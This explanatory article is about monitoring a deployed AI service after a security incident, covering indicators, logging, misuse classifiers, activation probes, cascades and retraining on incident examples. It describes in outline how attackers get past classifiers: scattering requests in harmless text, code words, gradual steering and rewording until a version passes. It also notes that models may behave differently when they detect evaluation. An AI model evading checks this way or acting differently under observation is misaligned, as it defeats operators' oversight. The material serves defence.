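# Monitoring a deployed AI system for renewed misuse after a security incident

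## What has to be watched after an AI security incident

Incident response is the work of limiting the damage, closing the gap and finding out what happened after someone breaks into or abuses an organisation's computer system. For a deployed AI system, such as a chat assistant or a coding agent, the first fix tends to be quick and partial, such as banning a batch of accounts, blocking some prompts or cancelling a stolen key. The operator then monitors the system more closely for a time, called the watch period, to learn whether the misuse is coming back and whether the fix holds. In Microsoft's guide for companies, *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, a watch period follows every stage of the repair and has explicit criteria for ending it.

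The operator may be the company that provides the model, or an organisation that runs an application on someone else's model. A provider can compare accounts across all its customers but often knows little about how an application uses the model's answers. An application's operator knows its users and the instructions it gives the model, but may not learn that the provider has changed the model.

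There is little settled guidance for either of them. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on 87 papers and three workshops and found that practitioners were unsure even what to measure. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed an update to the agency's general incident-response guidelines as future work.

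### What counts as an incident

A security incident here is an event in which someone compromises a deployed AI system, its data or the access to it, or defeats its safeguards to cause harm. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *When the Playbook Breaks*, count only compromises through AI-specific routes that traditional security systems cannot identify. That would exclude a thief who copies a key from a poorly protected file and attacks third parties through the owner's account, although the operator then has much the same follow-up work to do. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, propose two classes: attacks on the AI system itself, and harm from its misuse or malfunction. Their second class includes both hallucinations and state hackers who spread an operation over many accounts. The definition used here excludes malfunctions that nobody provoked, because they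 involve no attacker who could return.

An attacker can defeat a safeguard just by using the product. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude models for espionage, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group had to get past the measures that should have stopped Claude from helping, but it did not have to take over the model.

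Thieves can also steal an honest customer's access. In one case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's AI API keys from its software vendors. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a model on the key owner's account. The thieves used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

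The remaining target is the model or its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. Raunak and Cihon list poisoned data and compromised model suppliers among the possible attacks. A simpler attack requires no knowledge of machine learning. For example, an intruder could get into a shop's settings and delete the line in its support assistant's prompt that forbids giving out other customers' order details. Any user who asks for those details may then get them.

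### Return, imitation and leftovers

The same actor may return after the first fix. A banned actor loses an email address and perhaps a payment card, and a well-funded one has plenty of both. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported Anthropic's finding that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to harvest Claude's answers as training material, at a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Banning sixty accounts does very little to stop an actor on that scale. Security teams can recognize returning actors by what they reuse, so they search for indicators, which are recorded traces of an earlier attack, such as a payment card or a prompt template.

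Other people may copy the method. In November 2025 Anthropic documented an operating model in which AI carries out most steps of an intrusion by itself. By September 2026 it had spread to every class of actor the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download software, such as PentAGI, that provides much of the same machinery. Anthropic can describe only the cases it caught, and some of these actors may have developed the method independently. Either way, a new attacker using the method shares no card, device or address with the first, so the operator has to recognise the attack from what the accounts ask for and in what order.

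Part of the compromise may also remain after the response. A Russian espionage group in Anthropic's 2026 cases used AI to register its own devices in its victims' cloud systems, and a victim who only changes a password may leave such a device in place. In an AI service, what remains could be a second API key that the intruder created before the operator cancelled the first, a poisoned document among the files an assistant searches, or an old copy of the altered prompt that the next update restores. Operators detect changes by comparing current measurements with a baseline, the normal level and spread of a measured quantity. If the baseline comes from weeks when the intruder was already active, it includes the intrusion as part of normal activity, and whatever remains can go undetected for a long time.

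A renewed attack is misuse that starts after the first fix, by the same actor or by others using the same method. Leftover access remains from the original incident, so misuse can continue without a new attack. The remedy is to search for it early, while the investigation's findings are fresh.

### Watching the users and testing the model

After a security incident, operators can use two kinds of monitoring. Behavioural analytics looks for misuse by comparing the activity of an account or group of accounts over time with a baseline. Continuous model validation repeatedly tests whether the deployed model and its safeguards still behave as they should. Rao and colleagues draw a similar distinction within their six categories of monitoring practice, which they acknowledge overlap. Their "security monitoring" covers attacks and misuse, and their "functionality monitoring" covers whether the system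 continues to work as intended.

The stolen key shows why testing the model is not enough. The model works normally and would pass every test throughout the theft, while an honest customer's account is used to probe strangers' networks. Monitoring accounts would not reveal the deleted prompt line at first, because customers keep asking about their parcels as usual until somebody notices the leak and exploits it. A daily test that requests a stranger's order details has a good chance of exposing the change before then.

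After a safeguard has been defeated, the operator needs to both test the fix and monitor live traffic. If the known attack prompts vanish from the traffic after the fix, the fix may have worked and the attacker given up, or the attacker may have found new wording that nobody is searching for. Tests can settle whether the old wording still gets through, but they cannot cover wording that no tester has thought of, so the operator depends on live traffic to find it. Test results also may not fully carry over into use, since Rao and colleagues cite findings that models can sometimes detect an evaluation, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently outside it.

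One weakness of live traffic is drift, a change over time in inputs, outputs or user behaviour, whether harmless or not. A new school term, a price cut or a model update shifts the figures. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that detecting drift was a barrier and that setting baselines and thresholds was a gap. Usage data are also a poor guide to intent, because a penetration tester hired to attack a company's network and a criminal attacking it uninvited can send a model very similar requests.

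### From intrusion detection to behaviour analytics

The idea of detecting intruders by their behaviour is much older than language models. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a general model of intrusion detection, based on the assumption that an intruder using someone's account will not behave like its owner. The system keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour. It compares every new audit record (an entry in the log of what users did) with the relevant profile, updates the profile where necessary, and reports anomalies.

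Los Alamos National Laboratory was running a misuse detector on its main computing network by 1990. *NADIR*, by Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues, describes how the detector condensed activity into weekly profiles, one for each user and one for the whole network, and compared these with rules that experts had written. The rules matter because they can catch a user who has abused the network from the first day and so never departs from their own past behavior.

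Commercial products followed in the 2010s. According to IEEE's *User Behavior Analytics*, organisations had realised that guarding the edge of a network did not address threats that worked through legitimate accounts. According to Warner's *User Behavior Analytics (UBA/UEBA)* (2019), the research firm Gartner defined user behaviour analytics as a product category in 2014 and added "entity" to the name a year later. Entities are the non-human parts of a network, such as the servers, routers and connected devices listed in IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* The software might raise an alarm when a payroll clerk's account starts copying engineering files at night, or when a printer contacts machines it has never contacted before.

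### What is different about an AI service

Much of this carries over to AI services, but a few of its working assumptions do not.

Engineers can check a repair to ordinary software by replaying the failure. This is less reliable for a language model, which may answer the same request differently each time. Meghnagi and colleagues point out that the same malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next. If an attack still works one time in five, a single test has an 80% chance of missing it, so one clean result is weak evidence that the fix holds. Microsoft therefore tells operators to validate a fix across varied inputs.

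Attacks on an AI system are also hard to detect because they are written in ordinary language. Much security software searches for signatures, fixed patterns that mark a known piece of malware. A request for a phishing email has no fixed pattern, because the attacker can keep rewording it. When someone talks a chatbot into revealing another user's data, the network log shows just another successful request, as Meghnagi and colleagues observe. The hostile text can also come from someone other than the user. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre mentions documents, web pages and support tickets as examples. Operators therefore rely on classifiers, models that score a request, an answer or a whole conversation for a kind of harm. They can apply classifiers to past conversations only if their logs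 have kept the text.

The hardest difference to handle is that the attacker is often a registered customer. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It selected accounts with enough detail to study from a larger number of bans, so the figure doesn't measure how common such accounts are, but it does establish that these attackers regularly turn up among account holders. Denning's 1987 method can detect an intruder who behaves unlike the account's owner. An attacker who signs up under a false name is the owner, so there is no earlier honest use to compare against. If the misuse starts on the first day, it becomes the account's baseline, and the operator has to compare the account with others, including banned ones. The 1987 method still fits well when an attacker uses stolen keys, because the account has a history of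 honest use.

### An invented service, and four measures

In this invented example, a service has 200,000 accounts active each day. An attacker found a prompt template that passed off phishing pages as material for staff security training, and used it from 60 accounts until the operator banned them and blocked the template. The attacker has since opened new accounts, and 20 of them are among the 200,000 now active. Four reviewers can each check 25 accounts a day, so together they check 100, or one in every 2,000. The operator does not know that there are 20 accounts to find. Nobody knows this number in a real incident, which is one reason to use an invented example.

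Suppose that all other accounts are harmless and that an automatic check flags 216 accounts on a given day.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacker's accounts | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless accounts | 200 | 199,780 | 199,980 |
| Total | 216 | 199,784 | 200,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are real misuse, here 20 of 200,000, or 0.01%. Recall is the share of real misuse that the check flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 200 of 199,980, or about 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real misuse, 16 of 216, or about 7%.

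Recall is the share of the attacker's accounts that a check flags, and precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to the attacker. This check has good recall but poor precision. Only 16 of the 216 accounts it flagged are the attacker's, because harmless accounts outnumber the attacker's by almost 10,000 to one. The 216 accounts are also more than twice as many as the reviewers can get through in a day.

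Precision is easier for an operator to measure than recall. Reviewers learn the precision by working through the flagged accounts, provided they judge each one correctly. Recall also depends on the four accounts that the check missed, which are unlabelled among 199,780 harmless ones. If the reviewers did nothing but check 100 random unflagged accounts each day, they would find one of the four about once every 500 days.

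## Turning the incident's findings into detection rules and logs

An investigation of an AI incident produces specific facts, such as which accounts took part, what their users typed and how the model responded. The operator turns these facts into a watch list, a set of rules that software can run against the service's logs to check whether the attacker has come back.

*Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) says that an indicator is not much use without context. An internet address on its own could belong to the attacker's server, or to a hotel whose wifi the attacker used once. If the investigators also note what part the address played, when they last saw it and how long they expect it to stay useful, whoever runs the watch list can decide whether to block it, watch it or just log it.

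The rules also depend on what the logs contain. If a service stores prompts but not tool calls (the actions a model takes in other software, such as searching files or sending email), nobody can search for an attack by the order of its tool calls.

### Four levels of indicator

Security teams often rank indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change. The best-known ranking, David Bianco's "Pyramid of Pain", published in 2013, runs from the fingerprints of individual files at the bottom, through internet addresses and domain names, to the attacker's tools and methods at the top. Paine and colleagues explain that indicators near the top last longer but are less precise, because harmless software and people may share them. These indicators also take more work to find. In January 2023 the threat-sharing site AlienVault listed about 5.4 million IPv4 addresses but only 631 groups of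 attackers' methods.

The pyramid describes attacks on computers and networks. For misuse of an AI service, most of what investigators find falls into four levels: addresses and account names, prompt wording, the sequence of steps, and the goal or the output obtained.

The operator logs each account's email address, internet address, device, payment card and API key, and looks for exact matches with the banned accounts. Addresses and account names are the easiest identifiers to change. An attacker can get a new email or internet address within minutes, though a new card may take longer. One French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's 2026 cases used a tool that rotated among stolen API keys and mixed its traffic with that of the keys' owners, so a rule based on previously identified keys could easily have missed the next one. Matching internet addresses also produces false alarms, because cloud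 services and private networks put many customers behind one address. Even so, these rules take almost no resources to run, and attackers don't always change everything.

To match prompt wording, the operator logs the full text of each prompt and compares it with the attacker's template. An exact comparison fails if the attacker changes one character or inserts invisible ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, suggest converting text to a standard form to expose hidden characters, and measuring the edit distance between prompts. The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. If the template has 400 characters and a new version takes 12 edits to name a different bank, the two texts are 1 − 12/400 = 97% alike, and a rule with a 90% threshold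 catches the new version. A paraphrase that takes 300 edits is only 25% alike, so the rule misses it. To find paraphrases, the operator can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

Zhang and colleagues also propose comparing new prompts with ones that the service has already refused. A run of near-duplicates suggests that someone is looking for a wording that the service will accept. The signal makes sense, but their position paper does not measure how often it would flag harmless users, who also rephrase questions that the model wrongly refuses. Attackers can also change their wording in minutes by asking another model for a paraphrase.

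Victims of an attack have an advantage over other defenders in writing detection rules because they have the actual prompts. An article in the AI Incident Database calls prompts the new indicators of compromise, but notes that Anthropic did not publish the exact prompts from one of its cases. Other defenders have to guess those prompts before they can write rules for a prompt-matching tool such as NOVA.

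An attacker's sequence of steps is harder to change. The operator logs messages and tool calls in order and looks for the same progression, whatever the wording. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks a company's travel assistant for a hypothetical phishing email to test security, meets several refusals, and gradually steers the model towards malicious content. They propose watching for sudden shifts in what a user asks for, and for safety scores that fall from one message to the next. To avoid such a rule, an attacker has to find another method that works, which could take days or longer. A Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's cases found one successful attack path and repeated it, with slight changes, against about thirty AI companies, which is some evidence that attackers prefer to keep a working method. But that campaign lasted only about four days, so it is weak evidence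 of how long a method survives once defenders know it. An attacker can also divide the steps among several accounts, so that no single account shows the whole sequence.

The goal or the output obtained is at the top. The operator logs the answer and any files the model produced, and a reviewer or a classifier judges what they are for. A phisher can reword the request, split it into pieces or use another service, but still needs a convincing login page. However, a company's security trainers may want the same page.

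Paine and colleagues recommend combining imprecise indicators. Suppose that 1% of the invented service's harmless accounts ask for security-training material on a given day, and 1% generate a company's login page. A rule based on only one of these activities would flag about 2,000 harmless accounts. If the activities were unrelated, a rule requiring both would flag only about 20. But people who write security training often need imitation login pages. If half the harmless accounts that ask for training material also generate a login page, the combined rule would still flag about 1,000 of them.

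### How quickly fixed indicators age

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an attacker that made fixed indicators go out of date very quickly. The attacker, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, is the Russian espionage group that registered its own devices in victims' cloud systems. In the past, such a group would use its tools until security companies learned to recognise them, and then had to spend time and money on new ones. GTG-20006 gave this work to AI agents, which checked whether security products were detecting the group's tools and, if so, modified and rebuilt the tools until the products no longer detected them.

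Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get around detections faster than defenders can develop them. It does not say how long each rebuild took, so we can't tell from this case how long an indicator typically lasts.

These detections were for malicious software on victims' computers, but a similar loop should work against a list of blocked prompts. An attacker sees at once when the service refuses a prompt, and can have another model reword it until a version gets through. The operator can make this harder by running some rules silently, so that a match alerts a reviewer but not the attacker. The attacker may receive harmful answers in the meantime, so silent rules are best for signals that are harmless in themselves, such as a suspicious address.

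Other features of the operation were more stable than its tools. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, and Ukraine and military drones were a common theme. The group also used Claude to rebuild its tools, so an AI provider could look for accounts that keep asking for changes to a program after security products detect it. This rule would still work after each rebuild, but it could also flag honest developers who ask for help when an antivirus product wrongly detects their software.

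Indicators can also become misleading with age. A cloud company may reassign an attacker's old internet address to an innocent customer, whose activity then triggers a false alert. Paine and colleagues therefore want defenders to remove expired indicators, and note that automated systems can gradually reduce an ageing indicator's weight.

### Adding rules as the repair proceeds

Microsoft divides the repair of an AI system into three stages. In the first hour, the operator blocks known bad inputs, turns on content filters and restricts access. Over the first 24 hours, it extends these measures to related variants. It uses software to find the patterns because there may be thousands of items. Over the following days or weeks, it fixes the problem at its source, for example by updating classifiers or adjusting the model.

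Investigators can add to the watch list as they learn more. In the first hour, they may have only some account names and a few prompts, so their first rules will be the ones that go out of date fastest. A day later, they may have seen enough variants to write a rule that catches near-duplicates, but working out the full sequence of steps can take much longer. The later rules are still needed even if the first ones, which are quick to write, seem to work. In an article on incident response, Microsoft accepts block lists as an emergency measure but calls them "a losing proposition as a permanent solution" because attackers adapt.

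The signs to look for in the watch period after each stage depend on the repair. After the first stage, the operator might look for slightly altered versions of the blocked prompts, and after the second, for other ways of getting the same output. A new classifier in the third stage might also start refusing harmless requests. Microsoft does not say how long any of these watch periods should last.

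### The log record

To run rules at all four levels, the operator needs to log at least these eight fields for every exchange. The example entries come from the invented service.

| Field | Example entry | Use after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Account number, key number, device, internet address | Find everything else the account did |
| Time | 14:02:31, sixth message of the session | Reconstruct the order of events |
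| Model and safeguard version | Model 4.1, system prompt 18, classifier 7 | Tell a change in the service from a change in its users |
| Prompt | Full text and any documents retrieved | Search for reworded attacks and planted instructions |
| Answer | Full text and any files | Establish what the attacker obtained |
| Tool calls | Tool, target, settings, approval, result | Establish what the model did in other systems |
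| Classifier scores | Phishing: 0.71 | Find attacks that fell just short of an alarm |
| Enforcement action | Refused | Find repeated attempts at a refused request |

The first six fields largely follow the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's logging guide, which also recommends recording changes in settings, such as new permissions and replaced keys. Microsoft's (2026) playbook for reconstructing AI activity adds four things to record about AI agents: which ones are running, how they are configured, what data they may access and whether they used that access as expected.

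Version numbers are easy to leave out, but operators need them to interpret the rest of the log. If refusals of phishing requests double on the day a new classifier is deployed, either more people are asking for phishing pages or the new classifier is stricter. With the old prompts and the version numbers, the operator can run both classifiers on the same prompts to find out which.

An organisation that runs an application on someone else's model may not be able to fill in every field, because the provider may not disclose its classifier scores or safeguard versions. Zhang and colleagues call on cloud providers to offer controlled access to such signals without revealing how their models work. The provider, in turn, cannot tell an application's customers apart if the application sends all their requests through one API key without attaching an identifier for each customer.

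### Fragmented logs, missing standards and privacy

The NIST study by Rao and colleagues, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, lists several obstacles to keeping such a record. Its three workshops, held in April and May 2025, had 33, 26 and 157 attendees. Two reviewers sorted the attendees' comments into themes, and the team classified excerpts from the 87 papers in the same way. The study lists problems that practitioners and researchers mention but does not estimate how many organisations have each one.

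Fragmented logging is one of these problems. A single request may pass through a gateway, a classifier, the model and several tools, and each may keep its own log. After an incident, somebody has to match the entries from these logs. This is much easier if the operator gives every request an identifier on arrival and copies it into each log, as the Isle of Man centre recommends.

Attendees also complained that they had no standards to monitor against, and one wanted a common layer for security monitoring across providers. Without a shared format, two companies hit by the same attack may have trouble comparing their records.

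Privacy is a harder problem because the same details that help an investigator can expose a user. Attendees asked how to review system logs while protecting privacy. Removing names does not always protect users. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activity could help outsiders identify its user. They also cite legal limits on sharing logs that contain personal data, and promises to business customers that may rule out sharing altogether.

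Keeping logs longer helps because investigators often learn what to search for only after the attack. Suppose the invented service keeps prompts for 30 days, and its investigators discover the phishing template 45 days after the attacker first used it. The service has already deleted the first 15 days of prompts, perhaps including those from accounts that the attacker opened early and kept in reserve.

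A log of everything users type is itself worth stealing. Zhang and colleagues describe a travel assistant that books a flight correctly while its logging system stores the customer's card number in plain text. They recommend tracking the share of sensitive fields that the system masks before storage and watching for unusual access to the logs.

If full prompts are too sensitive to keep, the Isle of Man centre suggests storing a redacted version, or a hash with details such as the time, user and model. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. Identical texts give the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one, so the operator could find exact repeats of the phishing template but not near-duplicates. Redaction preserves most of the wording, though it may remove the name of the company that a phishing page imitates. Embeddings would let the operator search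 for texts with similar meanings, but Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes reconstruct the original text from them, so they need protection too.

A reasonable compromise for the invented service would be to keep full text for 30 days and the other fields for a year. The operator would copy any text connected with an incident into a restricted archive and keep it there until the watch period ends. After 30 days, it would still lose the text of prompts that nobody had yet connected with an incident. Microsoft advises organisations to reconcile logging with privacy before an incident occurs.

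### A watch list for the invented service

The invented service's watch list fits on one page. Before switching on a rule, the operator tested it on one ordinary day's logs to see how many accounts it would flag. All the numbers are invented.

| Level | What the rule matches | Accounts flagged in the trial | Response | Expiry |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Address or account | Card or device of a banned account | 2 | Review | 90 days |
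| Address or account | Any of 14 internet addresses that the banned accounts used | 300 | Log only | 14 days |
| Wording | The blocked template, with invisible characters removed | 1 | Block and review | End of watch |
| Wording | Text at least 90% like the template | 12 | Review | 30 days |
| Wording | Three near-duplicates of a refused request in one day | 150 | Log only | 30 days |
| Sequence | Mentions staff training, asks for a real company's login page, then asks to remove the training notice | 35 | Review | End of watch |
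| Goal | A finished login page imitating a real company, with a message that sends people to it | 400 | Log only | End of watch |

The rules that lead directly to a review flagged at most 50 accounts in the trial, half of what the four reviewers can check in a day. The three log-only rules produced 850 matches, which would take the reviewers more than eight days to check. The operator therefore sends an account from these rules to a reviewer only if it matches at least two of them. In the trial, 30 accounts did, which brings the total to review to at most 80.

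The trial is also a first search for the attacker. The two accounts that share a card or device with a banned account may be part of renewed misuse, so the operator should review them before treating that day's figures as normal.

Suppose the attacker's 20 new accounts have new cards, devices and addresses, and use a thorough paraphrase of the template. Rules that match the old details and wording will find none of them, so the operator must rely mainly on the sequence and goal rules, which are less precise. Once a reviewer confirms one of the accounts, the operator can add its card, device, address and wording to the watch list. Any other accounts that share those details are then easy to find, until the attacker changes them again.

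## Scoring conversations for the known attack

The sequence and goal rules on the watch list require judging what a conversation is for. Operators usually automate this with a scorer, a program that gives each conversation a higher number the more likely it is to be misuse. The operator picks a threshold and flags every conversation that scores above it. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so either figure is hard to interpret without the other.

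A scorer can stop a harmful answer if it runs while the model is still writing. Running it on the logs overnight allows more time for each conversation, but then it can only alert a reviewer.

### Four kinds of scorer, from cheap to costly

Text matching takes almost no compute, but it misses thorough paraphrases. Measuring similarity to known attack prompts takes slightly more, because a small model has to convert each prompt into an embedding. The program then compares that embedding with those of the incident's prompts using cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. In the invented service, a paraphrase of the phishing template might score 0.86 against the original. A real security trainer's request might score 0.83, because it covers the same subject and differs mainly in purpose.

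A probe is a small classifier that reuses numbers the monitored model has already computed. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word) in the text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on all the layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Only whoever runs the model can read its activations, so an organisation that uses another company's model through an API normally can't build a probe for it.

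A probe can score every token, and its designer has to decide how to combine the scores. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that this choice matters a great deal for long prompts. They hid requests for help with cyberattacks in very long stretches of harmless code. A probe that averaged over all the tokens missed 99% of these requests, because a few harmful lines hardly change the average. A probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed none but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The probe they chose for further tests takes the highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens. It missed 3% of the hidden requests and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

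The most expensive option is to have a second language model read the conversation, with written instructions on what counts as harmful. This could double the cost of a service if the second model is as capable as the first. The second model is better at catching disguised attacks. When another model had worked the harmful request into a story, the chosen probe missed 42% of attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. For conversations that turned harmful gradually, the figures were 26% and 14%. But Flash wrongly flagged 14% of harmless cybersecurity questions, twice the probe's rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and newer ones may do better on all of these tests.

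### Passing doubtful cases to a costlier scorer

In a cascade, a scorer that uses little compute checks everything and passes only the suspicious cases to one that uses more. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic developed their cascade in steps. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the company's earlier system, which had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Testers got past it by scattering a request through harmless text or by having the model answer in code words, which left each classifier with little evidence of misuse.

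Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that scores each answer together with the request. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older system. That is about half the rate, although two cases are too few for a precise comparison. The new classifier cost 50% more to run. An operator monitoring for phishing has the same reason to score requests and answers together, since a login page looks like ordinary web design without the request that explains its purpose.

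The cascade more than made up for this extra computation. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score passes a low threshold, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran this system silently on live traffic for a month. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%. The system used about one fortieth as much computation as the single classifier.

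If the hypothetical service handled a million exchanges a day at the same rates, the compute-intensive classifier would process 55,000 of them and the system would refuse 500.

Operators set the first-stage threshold low because a false alarm there only triggers a second check, while a missed exchange is never checked again. If the probe escalates 95% of phishing exchanges and the second classifier flags 90% of those, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. Averaging the two scores also helps, because the probe and the text classifier tend to make different mistakes. On attempted attacks, their rankings agreed less than the rankings of two text classifiers did.

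Testers spent an estimated 1,700 hours attacking the final system and found one serious weakness. All of this testing concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Phishing and hacking are probably harder to separate from legitimate work, so an operator shouldn't expect the same error rates there.

To detect cyberattacks, Kramár and colleagues use a cascade that accepts the probe's result if the score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and uses a language model only for scores in between. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash in 8% of cases gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty overlap. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain for the company's internal agents, with probes followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a human response.

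### Training the scorer on the incident's examples

After an incident, the operator has real examples of an attack that got through. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a defender can learn from very few such examples. It covered six kinds of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. For each kind, a language model used the observed examples to write about 1,000 prompts that applied the same trick to other harmful requests.

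Peng and colleagues then compared five ways of using this material. Training an existing classifier further on the generated prompts worked best. With one observed example of each kind of attack, this reduced the success rate of the same attacks by 99.6% and of altered versions by 93.6%. Text patterns written by a language model also worked well against the original attacks, but much less well against the altered ones. Without the generated prompts, 12% of attacks still succeeded against the retrained classifier, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

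This experiment started from attacks that somebody had already noticed. Peng and colleagues also warn that learning from examples is a poor defence if a single harmful answer could cause great damage. Learning from examples suits phishing better, because a phisher usually needs many pages and messages, and each one gives the operator another chance to respond.

Later work tried to detect new attacks automatically. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that treats prompts unlike its training data as possible new jailbreaks. It flagged 96% of new jailbreaks as unfamiliar and needed a median of two updates to block them all. However, this approach can miss new misuse that looks ordinary. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on two kinds of plainly worded misinformation. Its detector never flagged either kind, so it never learned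 to block them.

Ming and colleagues describe the process that the security company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update its own safety classifier. Staff first confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples. Language models use these to write about 4,000 training conversations, half harmful and half harmless. When a classifier had missed requests for help with gambling, the harmless conversations included requests for material that discourages gambling. Without harmless examples on the same topic, the classifier could learn to flag every conversation about gambling.

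The deployed classifier then scores each new conversation eight times. The system keeps every conversation whose scores are ever wrong or uncertain, plus a sample of the easy ones. It trains a new classifier on these conversations and the material from all earlier threats. The new classifier goes into service only if it reaches an F1 score of 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure out of 100. For gambling, recall rose from 43% to 99%, and the false-positive rate fell from 18% to 1.5%.

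Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a less widely used language, which the models that generate the examples handled poorly. Ming and colleagues limit the process to single requests or single exchanges, so it doesn't cover an attacker who gradually steers a conversation. They keep the human confirmation at the start because without it an attacker could more easily poison the training data with misleading examples.

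For the invented service, the 60 banned accounts should provide enough examples of the attack, and requests from genuine security trainers can provide the harmless half. All the attacker's prompts come from one template, so if the operator splits them at random into training and test sets, near-copies will land in both and the classifier will look better than it is. A fairer test would use paraphrases written by someone who has not seen the training set. The operator can then run the new classifier over the 30 days of stored conversations, which may reveal some of the attacker's 20 new accounts before they do anything else.

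### Calibrated thresholds and live traffic

In November 2026 the company Reflection AI published the Iris Cyber Probe, which detects help with cyberattacks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. At every token, the probe takes 5,120 activations from one layer of Reflection's Beam model and condenses them to 64 numbers. It uses these to update a memory of 128 numbers, from which it computes the score. Such a classifier is called "recurrent" because its memory carries over from one token to the next, so the score can depend on something the user wrote much earlier. The probe has about 350,000 adjustable parameters, far fewer than a language model typically has.

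A language model prepared the probe's training data by dividing about 52,000 conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelling about a million chunks as harmful or harmless. Alfano and colleagues then set the probe's thresholds so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless traces (full records of conversations, including any tool calls) in a separate validation set.

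With these thresholds, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks in the test set. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model given the text and instructions, detected 72.7% at its own 5% setting. The gap almost disappeared for whole traces, where the probe detected 94.1% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 detected 92.6%. An operator who only wants to know which conversations to review would therefore gain little accuracy from the probe, but it is much cheaper to run and better at finding the harmful part of a long conversation.

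The comparison of chunks also needs qualification. The probe flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks and Kimi K3 flagged 7.2%, but the probe still did better when Alfano and colleagues compared the two over the same range of false-positive rates. The probe was trained on labels produced in the same way as the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. On a separate set of short, isolated requests, Kimi K3 did better than the probe at low false-positive rates.

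The probe slows the system less when it has its own GPU. With 64 people using Beam at once, the probe reduced output by only 0.6% when it ran on a separate GPU, in addition to the four that ran the model. When it shared one of those four, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

The 5% figure from the calibration applies to the validation traces, which were deliberately challenging, and does not predict how much of another service's harmless traffic the probe would flag. Alfano and colleagues kept the thresholds fixed and measured how much the probe flagged in several kinds of traffic.

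| Harmless traffic | Share of sessions flagged |
|---|---:|
| Real users' coding sessions | 0.56% |
| Synthetic conversations | 2.48% |
| Deployment data | 6.93% |
| Conversations from the data vendor Handshake | 9.64% |
| Conversations from the security-testing company Gray Swan | 19.3% |

The Gray Swan figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of 8.6 percentage points, but the other figures differ enough to matter. A service for programmers might get far fewer false alarms than the calibration suggests, and a service for penetration testers might get far more.

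The calibration also doesn't measure precision in live use. In the test set, 45% of traces contained something harmful, but in the invented service only 0.01% of accounts belong to the attacker, so a much larger share of the alarms there would be false.

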